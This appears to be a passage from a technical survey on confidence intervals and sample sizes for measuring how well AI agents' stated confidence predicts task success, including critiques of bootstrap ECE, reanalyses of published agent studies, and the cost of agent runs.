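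Some of the offline findings would hold even with wider intervals. On WebShop, AUROC was 0.882 (interval 0.837 to 0.921) with the best calibration reward and 0.559 (0.479 to 0.636) with a reward for the task alone. These intervals would not overlap even if both were twice as wide. The finding that six calibration rewards did about equally well would also hold, since wider intervals would only overlap more.

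Resampling test data doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs. One training method reached an AUROC of 0.801 with one random seed and 0.876 with another, and the second value lies outside the first one's interval. Each of the online variants was trained with only one seed.

In the online setting, Hathidara resamples tasks. On ALFWorld, all four calibration rewards raised the AUROC of confidence in the first three steps, by 0.048 to 0.101, and all four intervals exclude zero. To find the source of the gain, Hathidara also compares successful and failed attempts at the same task, using only the 7 to 13 tasks that had mixed outcomes both before and after training. For the variant with the largest overall gain, this within-task AUROC changed by −0.092, with an interval from −0.262 to 0.062. The trained agent seems to recognise earlier which tasks it will fail, but seven tasks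 are too few to show whether it is any better at recognising failing attempts at a given task. The paper also reports about 100 paired differences, so around five of the 95% intervals would be expected to exclude zero even if training changed nothing.

ECE over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Hathidara attributes much of this to the agent learning how rarely it succeeds, since its mean confidence fell from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16. The drop in ECE is too large to be due to chance, but resampling tasks does not fix a problem with the bootstrap intervals around the ECE values.

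### Why the bootstrap fails for ECE

For a perfectly calibrated agent with 100 runs and ten bins, the ECE floor from chance alone is about 0.11. Each bootstrap replicate resamples data that already contain this sampling noise and adds more noise of about equal variance. The average replicate's ECE is therefore almost $\sqrt2$ times the floor, or about 0.16. A typical 95% percentile interval runs from roughly 0.09 to 0.22, although the true error is zero.

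*Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (2026) describes the same effect in medical prediction models. Taking absolute values turns negative gaps positive, which biases the average upward, and bootstrap resampling adds this bias a second time. The average of absolute gaps is also positive in practically every replicate, so the interval never contains zero, even for a calibrated model. The bias varies with sample size, which can make a small subgroup look worse calibrated than a large one. An agent would likewise seem worse calibrated on a task type with 30 runs than on one with 300, even if its confidence were equally good on both.

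The standard correction subtracts the amount by which the average replicate exceeds the original estimate. In the example above, that gives $0.11-(0.16-0.11)=0.06$ (0.07 with unrounded inputs), which removes only about 40% of the bias. With squared gaps, the same correction removes nearly all of it. *Simple, general strategies* corrects for bias inside each replicate, which makes some replicate estimates exactly zero. If at least 2.5% of them are zero, the 95% interval includes zero. The paper's corrections work best near perfect calibration and can slightly increase the error far from it.

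Bootstrapping the debiased estimator $T$ doesn't help, because drawing with replacement produces copies of runs, and the product of a run and its own copy is the square that $T$ leaves out. The replicates of $T$ therefore average close to the ordinary, biased squared ECE. For the ten invented runs from the first section, $T$ is −0.0275, and its replicates average about +0.025.

Consistency resampling redraws the confidence scores, then simulates an outcome for each from an assumed calibration function, which gives the true success rate at every confidence (*Evaluating model calibration in classification*, 2019). If the function sets the success rate equal to the confidence, the result is the calibrated null with the scores redrawn too. One can also fit the function to the data. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out that this works with smaller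 samples than ordinary bootstrapping but depends on the fitted function.

*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) draws two kinds of bands on calibration plots. Consistency bands show where a calibrated forecaster's curve would fall by chance, and confidence bands show where the true curve may lie. The paper prefers consistency bands by default because they show whether chance alone could explain the departures from calibration, though they don't show how large the true error might be.

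For that, the analytic interval of Sun and colleagues is the safest choice. It held its coverage better than the bootstrap and was shorter than the intervals from two general-purpose alternatives, subsampling and a method that splits the sample into parts.

### Coverage with few tasks

Coverage is the share of repeated studies in which an interval contains the true value. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured it by simulation in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. They drew 100 true success rates between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 datasets for each, with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval covered the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Both it and the bootstrap did worse with fewer questions. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, and a simple Bayesian interval did well at all sizes.

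Extreme success rates cause part of the problem. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time will succeed on every task in 36% of 20-task studies. Every bootstrap replicate then has a success rate of 100%, so the interval has zero width.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) tested more methods on samples of 15 to 100 items. Bootstrap intervals were too narrow in nearly every case. For the difference between two systems' success rates on the same items, no bootstrap variant reached 95% coverage, even with 100 items. One variant that adds noise to the redrawn values worked well on other data types, but its intervals became too wide as samples grew. Arawjo strongly advises against using bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items.

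Indeed's *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals for LLM Evaluation* (2026) is more favorable to the cluster bootstrap. It simulates a classifier with 70% accuracy on 100, 200 or 400 inputs, with up to five runs each.

| Method, with 200 inputs and 5 runs each | Coverage of 95% interval | Mean width |
|---|---|---|
| Redraw inputs, keep all their runs | 95.2% | 0.059 |
| Redraw inputs, then runs within each input | 98.9% | 0.078 |
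| Redraw inputs, keep one random run of each | 100.0% | 0.127 |

The second method counts execution noise twice, and the third gives the uncertainty of one run per input, although the estimate averages five runs. The cluster bootstrap does well here because 100 inputs is a fair number and 70% is a moderate accuracy. The simulated inputs also hardly differed in difficulty. All three methods give intervals of similar width when runs of the same task mostly agree, as they do in many agent benchmarks.

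The results are very different with few clusters. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) drew repeated samples from two real benchmarks, one made up of maths problems generated from templates and the other SWE-bench Verified, whose software repair tasks come from 12 code repositories. Each sample had 100 maths problems or 40 repair tasks, taken from either many sources or few.

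| Sample | Coverage, ignoring sources | Coverage, cluster bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| 50 templates × 2 problems | 92% | 97% |
| 20 templates × 5 problems | 69% | 93% |
| 10 templates × 10 problems | 51% | 85% |
| 1 repository × 40 tasks | 83% | 0% |

With eight, four and two repositories, the cluster bootstrap's intervals covered the true value 91%, 82% and 53% of the time. With only one repository, every resample is the same, so the interval shrinks to a point. On SWE-bench, the cluster bootstrap did worse than ignoring repositories altogether, because repositories explain only about 3% of the variation in outcomes, while templates explain about three quarters. Templates behave more like agent tasks with several runs each than repositories do. Qiu's sampling also split the templates into three difficulty levels, so ten templates meant only three or four per level, and a simple sample of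 ten tasks might do a little better.

To correct for this, Qiu takes the variation between sources from earlier results and widens the ordinary interval accordingly. This brought coverage for single attempts to 93–98% on the concentrated samples. It did not fully correct the interval for the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, where coverage with ten templates was only 76%.

### Hierarchical Bayesian models and their priors

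A hierarchical model also brings in information about how much tasks differ, but through a probability model. For task $t$ with success probability $p_t$, a simple version is

$$\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}=\mu+a_t,\qquad a_t\sim\text{Normal}(0,\tau^2),$$

where $\mu$ is the agent's general level and $\tau$ the spread between tasks. Priors on $\mu$ and $\tau$ state what values are plausible before any data. The model pulls the estimate for each task towards the general level, most strongly for tasks with few runs. Statisticians call this partial pooling. It avoids the conclusion that an agent with four successes in four attempts will never fail. Adding the log-odds of the stated confidence as a predictor would turn the model into a calibration slope with an allowance for repeated tasks.

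*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, recommends hierarchical models for AI evaluations with fewer than 20 data points and provides software for fitting them. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (ICML 2026) compares them with naive intervals, a bootstrap over items and a cluster bootstrap, on question answering and one agent benchmark. Methods that ignored the grouping gave biased estimates and risked finding nonexistent differences between AI models. On the agent benchmark, the hierarchical model's estimate of how much reasoning helps was four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the cluster bootstrap's.

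That figure measures stability, not coverage. An estimate can be stable because the prior constrains it, and a method that ignored the data would be perfectly stable. Bowyer and colleagues do report coverage, and for grouped questions only their Bayesian model had correct coverage at every sample size. But they generated the data from the same prior that the model used, which guarantees correct coverage on average. When they also tried true success rates that were mostly high or mostly low, coverage was generally still at least as good as the usual interval's, which is reassuring, although the usual interval is a weak baseline.

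The prior's influence depends on the quantity being estimated. For a single success rate, Bowyer and colleagues' uniform prior is equivalent to adding one success and one failure, which make up 29% of the information with five runs and 2% with 100. The prior on the spread between tasks matters for much longer, because only more tasks, not more runs of the same tasks, can outweigh it.

Their model for grouped questions has a parameter $d$ with a Gamma(1,1) prior, and the correlation between two outcomes in the same group is $1/(1+d)$. Under this prior, the correlation has a 50% chance of exceeding 0.59. That is reasonable for repeated runs of agent tasks, since Mustahsan and colleagues measured values from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA. But Qiu found a correlation of about 0.03 between tasks from the same SWE-bench repository, and the prior probability of a value that low is less than one in a billion.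 With only a few repositories, this prior would make the interval much too wide.

Luettgau and colleagues list the choice of prior among the decisions left to the analyst, but count it as an advantage that the assumption is explicit. This is fair, because the alternatives also make assumptions. The cluster bootstrap on five tasks assumes that those five represent the full range of tasks, which is hardly a weaker assumption than a prior. Earlier agents' results on similar tasks, where they exist, are a better source for the prior on $\tau$ than a software default. Without them, fitting the model under two or three different priors shows whether the conclusion depends on the choice.

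Hierarchical models are not always the most accurate either. Arawjo found that, for comparing two systems on the same pass-or-fail items, a simple adjusted formula by Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage than Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method and ran much faster.

### Choosing an interval

For claims about new tasks, the following choices fit the evidence.

| Metric | One run per task | Several runs per task |
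|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Wilson interval | $t$ interval on task means |
| Signed gap | $t$ interval on $c_i-Y_i$ | $t$ interval on task means of $c_i-Y_i$ |
| Brier score | $t$ interval on the logit scale | The same, on task means |
| AUROC | DeLong's method on the logit scale | Cluster bootstrap over tasks |
| ECE | Sun and colleagues' interval, with the calibrated null | The same, on one randomly chosen run per task |
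| Any metric after fitting a calibrator on the same runs | Nested bootstrap over tasks | Nested bootstrap over tasks |

The $t$ intervals on task means assume equal numbers of runs per task. With unequal numbers, Miller's clustered standard error is better for an average over runs. Using one run per task for ECE discards the other runs, but neither the analytic interval nor the calibrated null accounts for repeated runs of the same task.

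No interval in the table accounts for runs missing from the dataset, because every bootstrap replicate is missing them too. *Evaluator Failure Modes in Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* shows that scoring only completed runs on WebShop drops 47% of the usable sample, and that the dropped runs are about three times as long as the completed ones. In the paper's experiments, changing how runs were scored moved the results by far more than the bootstrap intervals suggested.

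Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. With so few tasks, it is more informative to list each task's result and add a hierarchical interval computed under two priors.

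## What experiments on recorded agent runs show

Lin and colleagues tested several of these statistical choices on real agents. Their main dataset has 300 runs on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from more than one document. The agent used Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024, and attempted each question once. It had up to six steps, and at each step it either searched or gave its final answer. It also stated the probability that its final answer would be correct. It succeeded on 65.7% of the questions, and 201 of the 300 runs took exactly three steps.

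Each of the 954 stated probabilities is one data point, labelled with the outcome of its run. The pooled ECE below covers all of them, using ten equal-width bins. Lin and colleagues compared the stated confidence with three main alternatives. The first was the same confidence after isotonic regression, a calibrator that fits a non-decreasing step function from old scores to new ones. The second was the product of the confidences the agent gave for its individual steps. The third was a logistic regression that used only the step number, to show how much a monitor could predict with no information from the agent.

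Adding the run's final length to this regression raised AUROC from 0.562 to 0.645, because long runs mostly failed. A live monitor couldn't achieve this gain, because the final length is unknown until the run ends.

### Refitting the calibrator doubles the interval

Lin and colleagues calculated each 95% interval twice, redrawing whole runs 2,000 times. The first calculation kept the fitted scores fixed, and the second refitted the calibrator in every redraw.

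| Score | Pooled ECE | Interval, calibrator fixed | Interval, calibrator refitted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.125 | 0.102–0.165 | 0.102–0.165 | 0.591 |
| Stated confidence, recalibrated | 0.028 | 0.018–0.076 | 0.017–0.133 | 0.588 |
| Product of step confidences | 0.084 | 0.060–0.132 | 0.059–0.130 | 0.630 |
| Step number only | 0.046 | 0.038–0.083 | 0.025–0.127 | 0.562 |

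Refitting doubled the width of the interval for the recalibrated confidence and slightly more than doubled it for the step-number regression. The other two scores have nothing to refit, so their intervals hardly changed. The choice between redrawing runs and redrawing steps mattered much less here, with margins of ±0.032 and ±0.027 respectively. These runs average only 3.2 steps, and the agent's confidence changes a lot from one step to the next.

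Refitting also changed the statistical significance of two comparisons. With fixed calibrators, the step-number regression had a significantly lower ECE than the stated confidence, but with refitting, the interval for the difference included zero. An AUROC advantage for the stated confidence became barely significant with refitting, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.112. Neither difference is significant after correcting for the twelve comparisons, so Lin and colleagues call these results descriptive.

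Some of the apparent AUROC advantage comes from the nested bootstrap. A redraw contains only about 63% of the distinct runs, and each calibrator trains on half of those, or about 95 runs. The AUROCs in the table differ by 0.029, but the average difference across redraws is 0.045. The nested bootstrap simulates a slightly smaller study than the real one, which puts fitted scores at a disadvantage against unfitted ones. Intervals that only just exclude zero therefore warrant extra caution.

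### Late steps with few runs

The pooled figures conceal a large change over the course of a run.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs reaching it | 300 | 299 | 256 | 55 | 29 | 15 |
| Mean stated confidence | 49% | 63% | 84% | 62% | 56% | 45% |
| Success rate | 66% | 66% | 68% | 35% | 28% | 13% |
| Signed gap | −0.166 | −0.025 | +0.163 | +0.278 | +0.283 | +0.320 |
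| Signed gap after recalibration | −0.072 | −0.027 | +0.014 | +0.263 | +0.316 | +0.414 |

The agent starts out underconfident and ends up very overconfident. Averaged over all 954 data points, these errors almost cancel, leaving a signed gap of about +0.01. The agent's confidence falls after step 3, but the success rate falls faster because the runs still going are mostly the hard ones.

Lin and colleagues didn't calculate ECE for steps with fewer than 30 data points, which excludes steps 5 and 6, where the gaps are largest. This is sensible because with 15 runs spread over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated score would have an ECE of about 0.3. But the signed gap at step 6 has a standard error of only about 0.09, so a gap of +0.32 is clearly not chance. Steps 4 to 6 together have 99 data points, and their signed gap is 0.381 higher than that of steps 1 and 2 (interval 0.248 to 0.505).

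Recalibration reduced the pooled ECE to 0.028 but did not improve calibration at the late steps. Of the 954 data points, 855 come from the first three steps, so a single calibrator for all steps mostly fits those. If an operator used the recalibrated score to decide when to stop a failing run, the score would be least reliable in the runs that had gone on longest.

### When the worst step looks bad by chance

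One way to check whether calibration changes between steps is to calculate ECE separately for each step number and divide the highest value by the pooled ECE. For the stated confidence, the highest ECE is 0.289, which is 2.3 times the pooled ECE. This looks like strong evidence that calibration depends on the step.

To check the ratio of 2.3, Lin and colleagues simulated a score that was perfectly calibrated at every step 20,000 times, with the same number of data points per step and the same bins. The median ratio was 2.20, and 95% of the ratios were between 1.13 and 5.02. A ratio of 2.3 is therefore ordinary for a perfectly calibrated score (p = 0.45). The ratio can be this high without any miscalibration because chance alone produces a higher ECE in small groups, and taking the maximum selects the step where chance raised ECE the most.

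Only the recalibrated confidence stood out, with a ratio of 9.3 (p = 0.001). Recalibration had made its pooled ECE very small, but its errors at step 4 remained.

The ratio test missed the problem in the original stated confidence, although the signed gap detected it easily in the same 300 runs. The ratio ignores the direction of errors, and its denominator grows when the score is badly calibrated overall. Changing the statistic made more difference here than moderately increasing the number of runs would have.

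### A stronger model and longer runs

Lin and colleagues ran Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same 300 questions in August 2026. It succeeded more often, on 71.7% of the questions, but its pooled ECE was about twice as high, at 0.248. It was overconfident from the first step. Its late signed gap was +0.608 (interval +0.333 to +0.843), but that estimate is based on only 13 data points.

For longer runs, Lin and colleagues used ALFWorld with a limit of 50 steps. Qwen3.5-9B produced 512 runs and Llama-3.1-8B produced 416, both on the same 134 games, and the intervals come from resampling games. Llama would also have had 512 runs, but they discarded three batches of 32 because the software that labels steps timed out. If the timeouts were more common in certain situations, the remaining runs are a slightly biased sample.

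Both models became more overconfident as runs went on. Between the first ten and the last ten steps, the signed gap rose by 0.536 for Qwen and 0.530 for Llama, with intervals of less than ±0.1. The 134 games were more than enough to detect an effect this large.

The AUROCs on ALFWorld are harder to interpret because they pool all steps. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.533 for Qwen and 0.293 for Llama, while the step number alone had 0.755 and 0.768. Lin and colleagues conclude that a monitor relying on Llama's confidence would do worse than one that ignored it. But Llama's stated confidence rose during its runs, and most late steps came from failed runs. This alone can push a pooled AUROC below 0.5, even if confidence at any given step ranks runs correctly.

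In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by calculating AUROC separately at different points in a run. They tested five open models on 646 web-research and expert-knowledge questions, running each model eight times per question, for a total of nearly 26,000 runs. The mean AUROC of the stated confidence rose from 0.60 halfway through a run to 0.85 at the end. They attribute the late improvement to agents abandoning one line of search for another, which makes earlier confidence irrelevant to the final answer. They give no confidence intervals for these results, but a mean difference of 0.25 across 15 combinations of model and question set is far too large to be chance.

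In their calibration figures, mean confidence at the end of a run was 65.0% and the success rate was 30.8%, a signed gap of 34.2 points. The ECE was also 34.2 points. The two are equal only if no bin is underconfident, so sorting the runs into bins added no information beyond the signed gap.

Lin and colleagues also measured how well step confidences predict the success of a whole run. They gave Qwen2.5-32B chains of four unrelated questions and counted a chain as a success if all four answers were correct. The model's confidence in each answer averaged 0.90 to 0.98, depending on the condition, but its accuracy was only 0.73 to 0.79. Multiplying the confidences predicted that 65 to 91% of chains would succeed, but only 29 to 42% did. A logistic regression removed most of this error, but fitting it required the outcomes of whole chains.

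Multiplying per-step success rates can also underestimate how many runs are error-free, because errors tend to occur in the same runs. For Qwen3.5-9B on ALFWorld, a planning program counted a step as an error if it moved the agent further from its goal. Multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gives 49%, but 62% of runs got through those steps without an error.

### What 25 or 200 labelled runs buy

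To test how many labelled runs a calibrator needs to be worthwhile, Lin and colleagues split their 300 HotpotQA runs 400 times into a part for fitting and a part for evaluation. When fitted on 25 labelled runs, both the isotonic calibrator and the step-number regression had a lower ECE than the raw stated confidence in about three quarters of the splits. With 200, they almost always did. AUROC didn't improve at any fitting-set size.

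Most of the gain in calibration can be explained by estimating the overall success rate alone. If a calibrator assigned that estimate to every run, its error with 25 runs would have a standard error of 0.095. The estimate would therefore be within 0.125 of the true rate, and so have a lower ECE than the raw stated confidence (0.125), about 80% of the time. With 200 runs, the standard error drops to 0.034, and the ECE would almost always be lower. These splits therefore don't show that 25 runs are enough to learn anything about individual runs. All 400 splits also reuse the same 300 runs, so "three quarters of splits" only approximates the chance that calibration would succeed in a new study.

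AUROC stays flat because neither calibrator uses new information about which runs will succeed. Isotonic regression can make two scores equal but never reverses their order. The step-number regression gives every run at the same step the same score, so more labels only make the estimates of those few scores more precise.

Llama on ALFWorld is the extreme case. With all steps pooled, its average stated confidence was lower for successful runs than for failed ones. A non-decreasing function can't correct that, so the best isotonic fit was practically constant. Recalibration cut the pooled ECE from 0.650 to below 0.001 and moved the AUROC from 0.293 to 0.498. The Brier score of 0.098 is exactly what a constant forecast would get.

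Better ranking requires a signal besides the stated confidence. On HotpotQA, the product of step confidences had a higher AUROC than the stated confidence and needed no labels. Labels can also improve ranking when the calibrator combines several signals.

### A linear calibrator with 48 inputs

Zhang and colleagues take this approach with 48 inputs, all drawn from the probabilities that a model gave to its own tokens. Nineteen measure how these probabilities change between steps, fourteen describe the first and last steps, ten measure how much the probabilities fluctuate, and five describe the length of the run and its steps. A logistic regression turns the inputs into a confidence score. One version keeps all the weights small, and another sets many of them to zero.

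Labels did improve ranking on 448 graduate-level science questions, where the second version had an AUROC of 0.706, compared with 0.614 for the average token probability in the last step. If about half the runs succeeded, that difference is about two and a half standard errors, even without accounting for both scores using the same runs.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the logistic regression with five more flexible models on 100 to 400 runs of SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. An LSTM and a Transformer, both neural networks, took the raw sequence of token probabilities as input. A smaller neural network, a Gaussian process and gradient-boosted decision trees used the same 48 inputs as the logistic regression. The logistic regression had lower average error throughout this range, and its results varied far less. The neural networks overfitted or fluctuated widely.

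The main reason is the number of parameters. The logistic regression has 49, including the intercept, and the penalty on its weights makes it less flexible than that number suggests. The version that drops inputs kept an average of 14 on SimpleQA and 5 on the 165 GAIA tasks. The small neural network has over 2,000 parameters. Zhang and colleagues put the LSTM and the Transformer at 3,000 to 6,000, but the layer sizes they list imply about 21,000 for the LSTM and more than 70,000 for the Transformer. A hundred runs provide only a hundred success labels, so neural models of this size can fit almost any chance pattern in them.

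The 48 inputs also summarize each run in ways that the sequence models have to learn from the labels. A researcher who already suspects that the first and last steps matter can calculate their averages directly, while the LSTM has to learn that those steps matter from a few hundred successes and failures.

Zhang and colleagues support their choice with a theoretical bound on the error that the regression makes on new runs. The number of inputs $d$ and the number of runs $n$ enter it mainly through the term

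$$BR\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2d)}{n}},$$

where $B$ limits the total size of the weights and $R$ the size of the inputs. Doubling the inputs from 48 to 96 raises this term by only 7%, which helps to explain why a regression with many inputs can work if its weights stay small. The bound itself is too loose to predict the learning curves. With $B=R=1$ and 400 runs, it allows the Brier score on new runs to be 0.36 worse than on the training runs, and a constant forecast of 0.5 has a total Brier score of only 0.25.

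The comparison may also favour the logistic regression. Zhang and colleagues tried fifteen penalties for it but list only one value for most settings of the rival models, so some of the difference could come from tuning. The learning curves cover only one set of questions. I still expect the simple model to win at 100 runs, but 400 runs of a different task might be enough for boosted trees.

More data makes more inputs useful. When Zhang and colleagues pooled 3,446 runs from seven datasets, all 48 inputs together gave an AUROC of 0.843, while single groups of inputs gave 0.783 to 0.828. The pooled figure is higher than the best AUROC on any one dataset, which was 0.816. Pooling mixes easy datasets with hard ones, and a calibrator that can tell them apart gets a higher AUROC.

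### Twenty-two scores on 50 to 200 tasks

Bouchard and Chauhan show most clearly how uncertain AUROC is at the usual size of an agent benchmark. They used 200 tasks that test the use of software tools, plus the 50 airline, 114 retail and 114 telecom tasks of τ²-Bench. They ran five models once on each task for the main evaluation, and three more times to measure how consistent each model was across attempts.

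They calculated intervals by resampling tasks. The median half-width was 0.10 in the 12 combinations of model and task set with at least 20 runs of the rarer outcome, and 0.17 in the other eight. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives almost the same values, 0.10 for 50 successes and 50 failures and about 0.18 for 13 of one outcome and 37 of the other. A researcher can therefore use the formula to predict these widths closely before running any agent.

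Intervals this wide leave most of the rankings of scores uncertain. On the airline tasks, the best score based on agreement between runs beat the best one based on the model's own judgement for all five models, but the paired interval excluded zero only for Qwen3.5-9B, where the AUROCs were 0.868 for agreement and 0.430 for the model's own judgement. Even with only 13 failed runs, that difference is about four standard errors, so neither making five comparisons nor choosing the best score of each kind on the same tasks is enough to explain it.

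Chance also doesn't explain all the negative results. Bouchard and Chauhan tested 12 scores based on token probabilities in each of the 20 combinations, for 240 cases in total. In 21 of them, the entire AUROC interval was below 0.5, meaning that higher confidence went with failure. If none of the scores had any predictive value, about six such cases would be expected. Fifteen of the 21 were on telecom tasks. For Qwen3.5-9B on those tasks, the probability of the first action had an AUROC of 0.23 and the average over all actions had 0.73, so an operator who used only the first action would have tended to trust the wrong runs.

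The extra attempts improved the agreement scores but did not make the evaluation more precise. On τ²-Bench, the mean AUROC of one score rose from 0.63 with one comparison run per task to 0.68 with three. The airline set still had only 50 labelled outcomes per model, although each model had run 200 times.

### Sample sizes and intervals in published studies

The table lists the main sample sizes and the source of the uncertainty that each study reports. The last two studies measured success rates, not confidence.

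| Study | Tasks per set | Runs per task and model | What the reported uncertainty covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, HotpotQA | 300 | 1 | Choice of tasks and refitting |
| Lin and colleagues, ALFWorld | 134 | 3–4 on average | Choice of games and refitting |
| Zhang and colleagues | 165–500 | 1 | Repeated fits on the same tasks |
| Bouchard and Chauhan | 50–200 | 1, plus 3 for comparison | Choice of tasks |
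| *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* | 200–1,014 | 1 | None reported |
| Li and colleagues | 157–289 | 8 | None with the main results |
| Mustahsan and colleagues | 26 in the hardest GAIA group | Up to 64 | Trials, treated as independent |
| Bjarnason and colleagues | 500 | 10 | Range between complete passes |

Few of these sets meet the old minimum from medical research of 100 cases of the rarer outcome. The first HotpotQA experiment barely meets it, with 103 failures, and the Gemini replay falls short, with 85 cases. None of Bouchard and Chauhan's 20 combinations reaches 100, and the smallest have 10.

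A ± sign can mean different things in these papers. Bouchard and Chauhan use it for half the width of a 95% interval over tasks. Zhang and colleagues use it for the standard deviation across fits with different random seeds, although they also state that all their experiments used one fixed seed. Either way, the 165 GAIA tasks stay the same, so their ± doesn't include variation from the choice of tasks. Zhang and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.686 ± 0.013 on GAIA, but the standard error from the choice of tasks is about 0.04 if successes and failures are balanced. A 95% interval would then be roughly ± 0.08, six times the printed figure.

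### Two published contrasts, read against the floor

On those GAIA tasks, Zhang and colleagues report an ECE of 0.118 ± 0.006 for a calibrator trained on seven other datasets and 0.142 ± 0.010 for one trained on GAIA. They present this as evidence that the general calibrator is better calibrated. The difference looks reliable if we take the ± figures at face value.

Judging from the Brier scores, the outcome variance is about 0.235. With that variance, a perfectly calibrated score on 165 tasks, sorted into ten evenly filled bins, would have an average ECE of 0.095 with a standard deviation of 0.023. The ECE of 0.118 is one standard deviation above that average, so it is compatible with perfect calibration. The other ECE, 0.142, is about two standard deviations above. Zhang and colleagues don't give the number of bins, which matters a great deal because with 15 bins the average would be 0.117,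 almost equal to the better result of 0.118.

The calibrators' ECEs differ by 0.024, about the standard deviation of one ECE. This difference would be significant only if the chance errors in the two ECEs had a correlation of at least about 0.86, which is unlikely when the calibrators sort the same tasks into different bins. By a rough calculation, detecting a true difference of this size with 80% power would take about 2,000 tasks. The calibrator trained on GAIA does better on the other two metrics, with a Brier score of 0.233 against 0.245 and an AUROC of 0.686 against 0.647. But the AUROC difference is also no larger than the standard error of one estimate, so the 165 tasks don't show which calibrator is better.

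A nearly constant confidence score can have a low ECE without distinguishing successes from failures. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* tests several calibrators on coding agents, including one built on DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B that succeeded on 22.5% of 200 command-line tasks. For that agent, a logistic regression on average token probability had an ECE of 0.006, by far the lowest of the four methods tested. But its AUROC was 0.482, no better than chance, and its Brier score was 0.175, almost the same as the 0.174 that would result from assigning 22.5% to every run.

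An ECE of 0.006 is lower than expected even for a perfectly calibrated constant prediction. On 200 new tasks, such a prediction would differ from the observed success rate by an average of 0.024 through chance alone. The cross-validation probably explains the low ECE. The study split the tasks so that every part had nearly the same success rate. A regression with no useful input predicts the success rate of its training tasks, which in this case almost matched that of the test tasks. The low ECE therefore comes largely from how the study split the data, and it doesn't show that the score would be this accurate on new tasks.

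The more informative scores have a higher ECE because they spread over more bins. On the same tasks, the study's version of Zhang and colleagues' calibrator had an AUROC of 0.698 and an ECE of 0.075, but its ECE floor with ten evenly filled bins is about 0.07. Ranking the methods by ECE would put the useless score first and penalise the better one for binning bias.

The study rightly bases its main conclusion on AUROC and Brier score instead. It finds that calibrators using a model's internal activations outperform those using token probabilities. The evidence for this is weak on the command-line tasks. For the larger Qwen model, the best AUROC was 0.814 with activations and 0.743 with token probabilities, a difference of about 1.4 standard errors if one ignores the pairing. On 1,014 database tasks, the same model's AUROCs were 0.842 and 0.743, a difference of about five standard errors.

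## What runs cost, and whether to buy new tasks or repeats

It might take about 2,000 tasks to determine which of Zhang and colleagues' two calibrators has the lower ECE on GAIA. Running an agent once on each task would cost about $3,700 at the average price per run on a 2025 leaderboard, and about $97,000 at the average price per run for a set of three-hour tasks from October 2026. A researcher who can't afford or find that many tasks may run fewer tasks several times each, or run only a selected part of a benchmark. Both choices affect what the results can show about confidence.

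### The price of a run

The lower price comes from the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, which made 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or $1.84 each. The average run used about 115,000 tokens. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) breaks down the costs for seven of these benchmarks. A pass here means one attempt at every task.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Median cost of a pass | Median cost per task | Range per task |
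|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (subset) | 50 | $163 | $3.26 | $0.08–32.00 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | $66 | $1.47 | $0.05–11.33 |
| SciCode | 65 | $67 | $1.03 | $0.00–9.62 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 | $276 | $0.92 | $0.02–5.37 |
| GAIA | 165 | $140 | $0.85 | $0.05–17.14 |
| TAU-bench Airline | 50 | $22 | $0.44 | $0.01–3.61 |
| USACO | 307 | $56 | $0.18 | $0.00–0.90 |

Testing a typical agent once on everything in the table costs about $790, the sum of the median costs per pass. The most expensive agent cost $2,829 on GAIA alone.

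Much of the spread comes from token prices. In September 2025, a million input tokens cost $15 for Claude Opus 4.1 and $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its memory, also affects the cost. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites a $22,000 comparison of agent configurations in which the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) calculated that, with the same model and at list prices, one coding agent cost $0.08 a run and another cost $1.86. Most of that gap came from prompt caching, where a provider charges less for input it has already processed.

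Longer tasks cost far more. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) measured mean costs of $3.90 to $89.90 a run on long research tasks in mid-2026, depending on the model. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models up to three hours for each of 77 tasks in a command-line environment. The average run cost $48.41, but much of that came from GPT-6-astra, which cost $397.16 a run. The median model cost $18.83 a run and the cheapest $3.71. One pass through all 77 tasks therefore costs between $285 and $30,581, depending on the model. These estimates use list prices without cache discounts, so they are upper limits. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the research organisation METR allowed up to $10,000 per run in a 2026 test of six models on one long optimisation task.

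Some tasks also need GPUs. In *Infrathon* (2026), where agents optimise AI infrastructure, 72 additional runs took 2,592 GPU-hours, or 36 per run. If a GPU rents for $2 an hour, that adds $72 to the cost of each run.

### Failures, labels and extra attempts

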